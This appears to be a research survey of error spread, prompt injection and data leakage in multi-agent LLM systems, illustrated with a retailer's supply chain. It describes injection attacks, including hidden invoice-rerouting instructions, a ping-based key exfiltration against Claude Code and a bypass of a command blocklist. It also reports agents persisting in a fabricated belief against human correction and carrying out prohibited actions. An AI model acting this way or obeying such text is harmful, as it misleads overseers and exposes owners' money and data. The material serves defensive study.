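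The formula also assumes that successive checks of the same error are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, so each check catches them 90% of the time, and half are subtle, so each check catches them 10% of the time. The average catch rate is still 50%, but 0.052 errors survive five stages instead of 0.039, because the errors that pass one check are mostly subtle ones that the next check is also likely to miss. The formula further assumes that every caught error is repaired and that checkers never spoil correct work.

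Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repair and damage in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects.

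The choice of planner had a large effect. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer 40.49% of the time and Gemini 7.35%. Barrak reports a repair rate of at most 10.01% for any later stage, and Reid and colleagues conclude from the study that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. But 10.01% matches 79 repairs out of all 789 cases, including those with nothing to repair. Barrak's other figures imply that wrong answers on the exam questions fell from 377 at the first stage to 228 at the last, a net drop of about 40%. On the logic questions they fell only from 478 to about 436, or 9%. How much a later agent can repair therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

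Errors spread differently when agents hear from several others than when they form a chain. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of a group's first agent and tracked how many agents adopted it. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In a more connected group, an agent can receive the same error from several neighbours and may adopt it each time. If each exposure has a 30% chance of passing on the error, three independent exposures have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Agents give instructions more weight than ordinary messages, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors spread than of how often agents adopt a small mistake.

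### Agreement on a shared mistake

Owners often ask several agents the same question and accept the majority answer. Suppose three agents judge whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three make identical errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

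Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the HELM test collection, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The 60% figure applies only to the smaller group, though it is often attributed to all 350 or so models. It also leaves out how often two models err on the same question, so nobody can use it directly in the voting calculation.

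Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always match it.

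Agents can make the same errors without any contact with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With language models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is error. Likewise, the second supplier is a poor fallback for the retailer if the two suppliers' agents run on similar models.

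Discussion between agents can make matters worse. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which the models are also agreeable to other agents. Suppose one of the three invoice checkers spots a forgery but, before answering, reads that the other two consider the invoice genuine. It may then agree with them, and the log will show a unanimous verdict. Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers. This keeps a correct minority view on record, but it can't help when all the agents start with the same mistake.

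### A shared record that drifts from the facts

A shared record can go wrong without any single mistake. Suppose the carrier's agent enters "delivered" when a truck reaches the retailer's yard. The suppliers' agents take this to mean "unloaded", and some weeks later the purchasing agent starts treating it as proof that someone has counted the goods. It then tells the payment agent to pay for cases that nobody has counted. Bisconti and colleagues call this kind of gradual change semantic drift and attribute it partly to repeated paraphrasing, but have not tested the idea.

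Drift can also start from something made up. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and a lasting memory. In mid-2025 four of the agents were organising an event in San Francisco. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts how o3 mentioned a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file and produced an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The file's name then seemed to confirm that the list existed. All four agents spent four days, at two hours a day, trying to recover the list, while people in the chat repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from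 its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

Accounts of the ending differ. AI Village writes that the agents gave up and recognised that there had never been a list, whereas Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in. AI Village suspects that the other agents tended to accept o3's statements without question and save them to memory. Yet the same agents ignored a real picture that Gemini had emailed to all of them, and the organisers couldn't explain why only some information stuck. Existing tests would not settle this because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, not how firmly it keeps that answer afterwards.

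### How well the remedies work

A fixed message schema lists the fields a message must contain and the form each must take. If the schema had required separate fields for the quantity and the arrival date, the Friday order could not have gone out as "same as last time". A gate could return any order with an empty field. The schema also has to define its terms, or two agents will still read "delivery date" differently. Even then, it would not detect that 12 kg should be 21 kg. Cemri and colleagues also found that message protocols alone are often insufficient.

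Barrak's results support structured handoffs less strongly than they seem to. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple chain got 61.42% of the programming questions right, and a chain with structured handoffs got 97.64%. But in the structured chains, Claude's first answers were wrong only 3.94% of the time, before any other agent had contributed, compared with 46.46% when it worked alone in the ordinary way. Most of the gain must therefore have come before the first handoff, perhaps from different instructions or a different answer format. On the logic questions, structured handoffs changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.8 percentage points.

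Strict formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined one framework running on a small model and found that between 22% and 57% of its failures, depending on the test, were answers in the wrong format. Stronger models probably make fewer of these errors. A rejected message is usually less harmful than a wrong one that goes through, as long as someone deals with the rejection.

A final check against the original task can catch errors that a schema misses. In the example, this means checking whether 200 cases reached the shelves by Friday, even if every agent reports that it did its part. Only the retailer can do this, since the other owners know only their own part of the task. When Cemri and colleagues added such a check to one system, task success improved by 15.6%. A language model is a riskier checker than a count at the warehouse door. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models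 used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

Using varied models is the usual remedy for shared mistakes, but it has the weakest evidence of these remedies. The Village already mixed models from three companies, and the false list still spread through all of them. Adding weaker models for variety can even lower accuracy, as happened in the vote on Colombian law. An owner who wants variety should measure whether the models err on the same cases, since models from different companies may still do so. Giving the checkers different information, such as the carrier's weighbridge reading, would probably help more than giving them different models.

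Tagging each entry with who created it and on what evidence addresses drift more directly, because agents can then tell a generated file from a verified one. In the Village, a tag would have shown that Sonnet had created the file itself, after o3's request and without evidence. But agents could ignore a tag, just as they had already disregarded plain statements from people. The tag is more likely to work if a gate enforces it, for example by refusing to pass on a mailing list that has no recorded source.

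Rollback returns a system to a saved state from before the error. To use it, the owner has to know when the error entered and clear every copy. Deleting the empty file would not have been enough in the Village, because the agents' memories also referred to the list. When there are five owners, each can restore only its own system. Rollback also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents in the Village later tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

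Removing the source of the errors is a last resort and tends to come late. According to Reid and colleagues, the Village's operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. AI Digest's *o3* gives the model's departure date as 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event.

### When more agents reduce error

Adding agents improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from three companies. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. Teams whose agents exchanged messages directly did 9.2% better at finding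 information on the web. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

A coordinator seems to help by catching errors before it combines the agents' work. When agents worked separately and the system combined their answers without checking them, errors in the step-by-step record grew by a factor of 17.2. With a coordinator, the factor was 4.4. Catching about three quarters of the errors would account for that difference.

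These factors do not mean that the teams failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often. If a single agent fails 10% of the time, a team cannot fail 172% of the time. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent if the agents err independently and any uncaught error spoils the final result. Under those conditions, a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents.

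Teams also tended to stop outperforming a single agent once that agent got more than about 45% of a task set right, because the drawbacks of coordination then outweighed its benefits. The fixed computing budget probably contributed, since each team member had less computing power than an agent working alone. An owner who paid for more computing power might see better results. The statistical model behind these patterns explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back.

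In these experiments, one operator chose the structure and could place a coordinator above every agent. The retailer has no such power over the other four owners, and a coordinator that checked every agent's output would raise the same objections about commercial secrets as shared monitoring.

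## Instructions that spread and data that leaks

The links between agents can carry an attacker's instructions as easily as an honest mistake. Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in a manufacturer's online catalogue for any AI agent to put a different account number on invoices and copy the hidden text into its own messages. If the first supplier's sales agent reads the catalogue and complies, the purchasing agent receives the text with the next quote. Private information can flow the other way, often without an attacker. The sales agent might tell another customer that a large order has used up the supplier's stock, which could reveal the retailer's plans.

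### Why models mistake content for commands

Engineers call the hidden instruction a prompt injection. The model should treat the text as material for its task, but follows it as a command. Ordinary programs can keep commands separate from data. When a shop's software looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model receives its owner's instructions, other agents' messages and any documents as one sequence of text, and all of it influences what the model writes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the owner's instructions priority. This training makes a model less likely to obey outside text, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on how easily untrusted content interferes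 with the instructions that should control a model.

An agent can't ignore every outside instruction, because its job requires following some of them. If a supplier asks a purchasing agent to confirm an order by noon, the agent should probably reply by then. It has to judge which requests belong to its task, and attackers write their text to mislead that judgement.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as a model it had in production four months earlier. But test scores may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests, while its earlier models remained highly vulnerable to an automated attacker it had trained. According to The Decoder's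 *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI accepts that such attacks on browser agents may never disappear completely.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will mislead the worker, so the employer limits what the worker can give away. Such limits reduce the harm one agent can do, but an agent with no access to money can still pass an instruction to an agent that has access.

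### When an instruction spreads

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea of text that copies itself from one cooperating agent to the next. The wider idea is slightly older, since the paper cites work from earlier that year on a worm that spreads through email assistants and an image that attacks groups of agents.

Lee and Tiwari put a single compromised agent into simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, which ran on GPT-4o and talked in random pairs. The instruction it carried reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns. Their figures imply about 10.7 turns for all 50 in the largest, so five times as many agents took little more than twice as long. The instruction spread fast at first because each newly compromised agent became another source, then slowed once few uncompromised agents were left. When the agents' memory system rated the instruction as unimportant,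 it stopped spreading after three turns, because an agent has to retain an instruction long enough to pass it on.

Whether such a text spreads depends on *R*, the average number of new cases per compromised agent. If a compromised agent reaches *k* other agents, and each has probability *p* of accepting the instruction and becoming a source itself, then *R* = *k* × *p*.

If a compromised agent reaches 8 others and each accepts with probability 0.2, it compromises an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 others, so *R* is 1.6. The second round adds an average of 2.56 compromised agents, and the fifth adds about 10.5. A gate that stops half the messages lowers *R* to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so each round is smaller on average than the one before and the spread dies out. Before it does, an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents are still compromised, including the first.

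The threshold is *R* = 1. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a number of contacts. Exponential spread requires each agent to interact with more than 1/*p* others, or more than five if *p* = 0.2. In the example, a gate has to stop more than 37.5% of the messages to bring *R* below 1.

Chance also affects whether an attack spreads, particularly at the start. With *R* at 1.6, the first agent has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of compromising no other agents, and about 30% of outbreaks die out without intervention. An owner who has seen one attack die out therefore can't conclude that the system is below the threshold.

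*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks *R* into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the probabilities that a message arrives, takes effect and persists in the receiving agent. Because these factors multiply, several modest measures can have a large combined effect. For example, a gate that stops half the messages and monitoring that halves the active time would together reduce an *R* of 1.6 to 0.4.

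Cleaning up compromised agents may not end an outbreak, because others can compromise them again. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this with a probability γ that someone cleans a compromised agent in each cycle. Until then, the agent keeps sending. The share of agents compromised at any time settles at

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + *kp*)

whenever this is above zero. With *kp* = 1.6, cleaning 5% of compromised agents per cycle leaves about 95% of the population compromised, and cleaning 50% still leaves 27%. The outbreak ends only if owners clean more than about 62% per cycle. The formula gives a projection for a uniform network, and nobody has observed an outbreak that settled in this way.

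### What the calculation leaves out

Clustering usually slows the spread. Companies that trade with each other often share other partners, so many of the eight messages may go to agents that have already accepted the instruction. If five of the eight do, only three can produce new cases, and *R* falls from 1.6 to 0.6.

Repeated contact has the opposite effect. Suppose each of the eight agents receives the instruction in five separate messages and decides afresh each time. The chance that an agent accepts at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and *R* rises to 5.4. If a gate stops half of these messages at random, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% and *R* to 3.3, so the gate that contained the spread in the first calculation now only slows it. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since an agent that has refused a message once is likely to refuse an identical one.

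When agents share models, an average acceptance rate isn't enough to predict how far an outbreak will spread. A rate of 20% may mean that every agent accepts one time in five, or that a fifth of the agents run on a model that always accepts while the rest never do. If agents mix at random, *R* starts at 1.6 in both cases, but in the second the outbreak can reach only that fifth of the agents. If eight neighbouring companies all bought the vulnerable model, *R* among them could be close to 8. Similarly, a gate that recognises half of all malicious texts may stop every copy of one text and no copies of another.

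The text can also change as agents rephrase it. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideological messages along chains of up to ten agents. In some chains, the ideology faded while the message kept spreading just as well. A gate that checks for the original wording could miss later versions, although the changes may make the text less harmful.

### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offered a first look outside the laboratory at attempts to give such agents instructions. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours in late January 2026. They found 506 posts (2.6%) with instructions aimed at AI readers. One account wrote 60 of these, almost all duplicates.

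The 506 posts are attempts, and the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed or passed anything on, so it gives no value for *R*. Larger counts exist but are less reliable. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's paper, found 13,799 injections in 137,014 items, or about 10%. It reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but the stated counts, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, give 8.8%.

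### Spread in tests with current models

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, put one compromised agent into a team of six that worked on a software project. They used an automated search to find messages that spread well, and counted an agent as compromised only if its memory file clearly promoted the planted idea. A message about AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more widely. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost completely immune. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

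*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), published a month later, simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people who each had a personal AI assistant. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, but they read and wrote documents that their users shared. One document in each group contained a malicious instruction. On average, the attacker's goal ended up in the memories of 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

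The researchers also measured *R* in larger groups of 30 assistants with three malicious documents. Assistants compromised early each compromised 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uncompromised assistants ran out. About 53% of compromised assistants compromised no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

Assistants' limited exposure to malicious documents did more to contain the spread than their resistance did. Across the four models, an assistant that read a malicious document adopted the goal it contained 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that uncompromised assistants read were malicious. Malicious documents also remained after a conversation ended. One directly compromised 14 assistants over 41 time steps, so clearing an assistant's memory would not have stopped it from reading the document again.

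The main runs relied on a service operated by the attacker, which restored the malicious text whenever an assistant sent it a document. Strict limits on outside connections would remove this mechanism. The effort needed to find a text that worked also differed between models. The search took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Stronger models may therefore make an attack more expensive but not impossible. According to the same paper, OpenAI reported that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models against attacks, although it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

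An agent may also continue harmful work that it would rarely start. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks and recorded which prohibited actions they carried out. The rate was between 0% and 5% on normal tasks, depending on the model, but between 40% and 95% when the agents inherited a half-finished job that was already going wrong. The rates for inherited jobs were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful action. Wu and colleagues wrote the unsafe history directly into each agent's context, which may influence an agent more than a message from a stranger's agent would. They measured a single handoff and did not show that the harmful behavior could keep spreading on its own.

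### Losing track of who may know what

A carrier needs a customer's delivery address, but a rival retailer shouldn't have it. Whether an agent may disclose a fact depends on who is asking, their purpose and their relation to the fact's owner, and an agent that serves several parties has to get this right for every combination. Suppose a sales agent holds 20 facts about each of 30 customers, or 600 facts in total. If any of the 30 customers might ask about any fact, there are 18,000 pairs of fact and recipient, and only 600 of them involve customers asking about themselves.

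Shim and colleagues point out that tools create new privacy risks by placing information from different owners into one context. The sales agent may have the retailer's discount and a rival's question in the same text, with nothing outside the model to keep them apart. An instruction to respect confidentiality is just more text that influences the model's output.

Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%, in situations where people would have kept it to themselves. The leaks persisted when the researchers told the models to protect privacy. Those models are long out of date, but later tests still found leaks. Shim and colleagues recount that, in the PrivacyLens test, models that could state a privacy rule broke it when they used tools. Privacy reminders reduced the leaks but did not eliminate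 them.

Newer tests also examine the steps agents take to reach an answer. Shim and colleagues describe ConVerse, in which one agent tries to extract information from another in conversation, and MAGPIE, in which agents need some private information to reach a joint result. Another test, SPILLAGE, showed that agents can reveal facts through clicks and scrolling without stating them.

Checking only the final answer would miss many such leaks. Suppose the retailer asks its purchasing agent for a summary of the week's orders. The summary contains nothing confidential, but while negotiating, the agent told a supplier that the retailer would pay almost anything for delivery by Friday. The supplier now knows it can raise its price, and the retailer can't take the message back.

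Defences that rely on the model's judgement can fail when a request doesn't look like a request for information. Shim and colleagues tested detailed instructions that required an agent to check who was asking and to obtain consent. Known attacks extracted between 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items. Three new attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% without injecting any instructions. One presented the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document, so the agent never applied the consent check. In another, the agent wrote nothing sensitive, but its edits showed which records were genuine.

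### Harmless pieces that reveal a plan

A company's plans can leak through answers that are not confidential individually. Suppose the retailer plans to launch a new drink in mid-March, and a rival retailer uses the same supplier and carrier. The rival's agent asks the supplier's agent about stock and learns that one customer has ordered 12,000 cases of a new product. It then asks the booking agent about trucks and learns that the trucks serving the retailer's stores are full on 12 March. Both answers are ordinary customer service, but together the order volume and the delivery date suggest what the retailer is planning and when.

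The gain from combining them can be large. Suppose the retailer launches one product a year, so the chance of a launch in any given week is about 2%. Suppose also that every launch week has both an unusually large order and deliveries concentrated on one day, and that each of these occurs in 10% of other weeks. Each fact then makes the odds of a launch ten times higher. The rival should put the chance of a launch at 17% if it learns one fact and 67% if it learns both. This assumes that the two facts are unrelated in ordinary weeks. If holidays tend to produce both, the rival should be less confident.

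Neither the supplier nor the carrier can see this leak in its own log. The supplier doesn't know what the booking agent said, and the carrier may not know what is in the cases. Even if both companies reviewed every message, they could approve both answers.

The same thing can happen inside a single workflow. Dai and colleagues describe a task in which one agent retrieves a sensitive file, another rewrites it and a third sends the result outside the company. Each step seems reasonable alone. Across four sets of harmful tasks, some of which didn't involve data leaks, 69.3% succeeded without a defence. Three defences that examined the current request or the next action reduced this to between 27.5% and 45.7%, and one that followed the whole workflow reduced it to 12.7%. But the researchers ran all the agents in one system and could observe every step, while nobody in the retailer's arrangement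 can observe every step at both the supplier and the carrier.

### How the pattern of links changes both flows

The number of links matters less than which agents have them. The table compares four ways to connect 50 agents, assuming that an agent sends one message to each of its contacts and that each recipient accepts a malicious instruction with probability 0.2.

| Pattern of links | Agents the first one compromises directly, on average | Agents that receive a leaked detail directly |
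|---|---|---|
| Chain, each agent writing to the next | 0.2 | 1 |
| Eight contacts per agent | 1.6 | 8 |
| Hub, starting at an outer agent | 0.2 | 1, the hub |
| Hub, starting at the hub | 9.8 | 49 |
| Broadcast, everyone reading everything | 9.8 | 49 |

A chain can't sustain growth, because each agent has only one successor. With a broadcast channel, adding agents raises *R* even if each agent is hard to fool. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that on a forum where every trading agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it considered would pass the threshold with more than ten agents. This implies an acceptance rate of roughly 10%, and cutting that rate tenfold wouldn't lower *R* if each message also reached ten times as many agents.

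The average number of contacts can mislead when agents are connected through a hub. The 50 agents average 1.96 contacts each, which gives an *R* of only 0.39. An instruction that starts at an outer agent stops there four times out of five. Otherwise, it compromises the hub, which then compromises an average of 9.6 of the other 48 agents. Leaks are also most likely at the hub, because it holds information from 49 other agents and has to keep track of who may know what.

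The retailer's arrangement looks safe by this measure if we count only the links among the five agents. Each agent sends messages to two or three of the others, so at *p* = 0.2 no agent's *R* is above 0.6. But the carrier has other customers, which the retailer can't see in a diagram of its own links. If the carrier's booking agent writes to 200 shippers, it could compromise 40 of their agents.

Experiments generally support the view that the network's shape matters. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, adoption was low when the first compromised agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest. This may be partly because the researchers had developed the messages in a fully connected team. Lee and Tiwari found that attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three largest spreaders were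 each the most widely read agent in their run, so an owner with limited resources could screen the most widely read documents first.

Removing links can also make a system less useful. If the booking agent stopped sending tracking updates to the purchasing agent, the retailer would learn of a delay only when the truck failed to arrive. If the purchasing agent dealt with one supplier instead of two, only that supplier would see its plans, but the agent would have no competing quote. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues, found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can impair cooperation.

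The size of this loss probably depends on the task. Lee and Tiwari note that showing agents less of the message history also saves computing power and avoids overloading them. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues described earlier, teams with a central coordinator did far better than a single agent on financial analysis, so agents don't always need direct links to one another. Cutting links fails if agents find other ways to communicate, which a later section covers.

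A selective gate may lose fewer legitimate messages than removing links, for the same reduction in *R*. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 carries a malicious instruction. Removing half of all links at random lowers *R* from 1.6 to 0.8 but loses about 500 legitimate messages in every 1,000. A gate that stops half of the malicious messages and 2% of the legitimate ones also lowers *R* to 0.8, but loses about 20.

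## How a gate decides what may cross between systems

A gate that blocks malicious messages and lets nearly all the others through needs some way to tell them apart. It could judge the wording, but attackers choose their wording to get past it. The more dependable gates look at where the data in a message came from and who is about to receive it. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to tell the carrier which day to deliver, over a direct link that the two companies have added for this purpose. A gate on that link works in seven steps:

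1. It intercepts the message before it leaves the retailer's system.
2. It establishes who the sender and the receiver are, using a register that the agents can't edit.
3. It reads the labels on the data that went into the message, and gives a label to any data without one. A label is a tag that records who may receive the data and how far to trust its source.
4. It combines these into one label for the whole message.
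5. It compares the combined label with the rule for that receiver.
6. It passes the message, changes it, holds it for a person to decide, or blocks it.
7. It records the decision and the labels behind it.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, built a gate of roughly this kind into the software that runs an owner's agents. The software identifies the receiver itself rather than relying on the model, which might mistake an attacker's server for the carrier after reading a malicious message. The gate checks again at the moment of sending, in case a permission has changed since the agent asked. It keeps records to explain past decisions but never uses them to justify new ones, so proof that the carrier received a date yesterday doesn't entitle it to one today. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, the software marks the outcome as unknown and does not simply resend, since resending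 a payment, for example, could mean paying twice.

### Why every crossing has to go through the gate

Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that everything passing between the systems go through the gate. If the purchasing agent can also write to the shared delivery record, a gate on its messages to the carrier can't guarantee that the carrier learns only what the gate allows. The carrier could learn the retailer's discount from the record, and the gate's log would show no violation.

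*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and places the check outside the model. One attack it analyses involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker.

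*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in the same product. When an agent joined several commands in one line, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. Zhou and colleagues also point out that an agent able to run Python can often avoid such a list, because a short program can open a forbidden file without using any forbidden command. Even Zhang's software has a known exception, a read-only inspection of a code repository that runs before the ordinary permissions apply.

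A gate that covers every route can still be in the wrong place. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly useless, since the same click may place an order on one page and cancel one on another. A system called ceLLMate instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, where the difference is visible.

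Christodorescu and colleagues also warn against using a language model as the gate. If the model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. An automated attacker could make that many attempts quickly. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, provided the information it receives is correct.

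### Labels and the rule for combining them

Most such rules are based on information-flow control, which labels data and limits where labelled data may go. Its classic statement is Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Researchers including Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, have adapted it to AI agents.

The labels are ordered from less strict to more strict, though some pairs can't be ranked. Data for the retailer and the bank, for example, is neither more nor less secret than data for the retailer and the first supplier. But for any two labels, there is a least strict label that is at least as strict as both, and anything derived from data with those two labels receives it. A set of labels is called a lattice if it has this property and any two labels also have a strictest label that is no stricter than either.

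*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this that suits data with several owners. Each label lists the parties who may read the data. A shorter list is stricter, and combining two labels keeps only the parties that appear on both. With the five owners in the example, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists, from everyone to no one.

A label has to record secrecy and trust separately because they vary independently. The retailer's bank balance is secret and comes from a trusted source. A supplier's quote is also secret, but the retailer can't be sure it's accurate or free of hidden instructions. The bank's list of holidays and an anonymous web page are both public, but only the list is trustworthy. The 32 lists of readers and two levels of trust give 64 possible labels.

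A combination is at least as secret as its most secret ingredient and no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy one. If *c* is the secrecy of a piece of data and *i* is its trust level (its "integrity" in the technical literature), Girrens and Wang write the rule as

(*c*₁, *i*₁) combined with (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (*c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂, *i*₁ ⊓ *i*₂)

Here ⊔ picks the lowest secrecy level that is at least as high as both, and ⊓ picks the highest trust level that is no higher than either. Data may then flow from a source to a destination only if two conditions hold:

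*c*(source) ≤ *c*(destination) and *i*(destination) ≤ *i*(source)

The first condition stops secrets from reaching a receiver that is not cleared for them. The second stops untrusted data from being used for an action that requires trusted data. The two conditions come from separate work in the 1970s, by Bell and LaPadula on secrecy and by Biba on trust.

Labels also have to carry over to decisions based on the labelled data. Suppose the purchasing agent's plan is to pay today if the supplier's message contains the word "urgent". The payment instruction then contains nothing from the message, but the supplier has still influenced it. So when an action depends on a condition, SPA gives the action the label of the data in that condition. Rewriting doesn't remove a label either, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted. In Zhang's software, data also keeps its labels when one of an owner's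 agents hands it to another. Otherwise an agent could remove a label by having another agent pass the data on.

### A delivery date that the carrier may not see

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses the delivery day so that the retailer's account will hold enough money to pay and a discount from the first supplier still applies. It uses two pieces of data:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Forecast of the account balance | Retailer, bank |
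| Terms of the discount | Retailer, first supplier |
| Delivery day chosen from both | Retailer |

Only the retailer is on both lists, so only the retailer may read the result. When the agent writes "Please deliver on Friday" to the carrier, the gate blocks the message because the carrier is not on both lists. The same rule prevents the first supplier from learning when to load the truck. As a result, the goods will never arrive, even though the rule has worked as designed.

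The retailer can solve this with a release rule, an authorised exception that lets labelled data go to someone its label would exclude. The rule might let the carrier and the supplier receive the delivery date for a confirmed order and nothing else. If the agent writes "Please deliver on Friday, since we can't pay before Thursday", the gate sends only the date. The balance and the discount keep their labels, so the agent can't send them under the same exception. A carrier that sees many dates may still guess when the retailer tends to have money. The retailer has to decide whether that matters, because the gate can't measure how much the dates reveal.

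A person can also approve a single release. In Zhang's software, such an approval applies to one sender, one receiver, the exact content and the specific versions of the data it is based on. Sending the message uses up the approval. If the agent changes Friday to Monday in the message, it needs a new one. A standing rule requires less work, but it applies to cases that its author never considered.

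### A quote that may inform a payment

The first supplier's quotes and invoices come from outside, so the retailer's gate marks them as untrusted. The retailer still needs them to know what to pay, and it can use them safely by treating the parts of a payment separately. The decision to pay has to rest on a trusted source, such as the warehouse's own count of the goods, so an invoice can't authorise a payment. The account number has to come from the retailer's file, so an invoice with a new account number can't redirect the money. The amount may come from the invoice if it matches the order and stays below a set limit.

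Girrens and Wang use a similar case to show why protecting the agent from hidden instructions isn't enough. On Monday, a user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent can ignore every hidden instruction, follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the attacker. The label therefore has to stay with the account number in the agent's memory.

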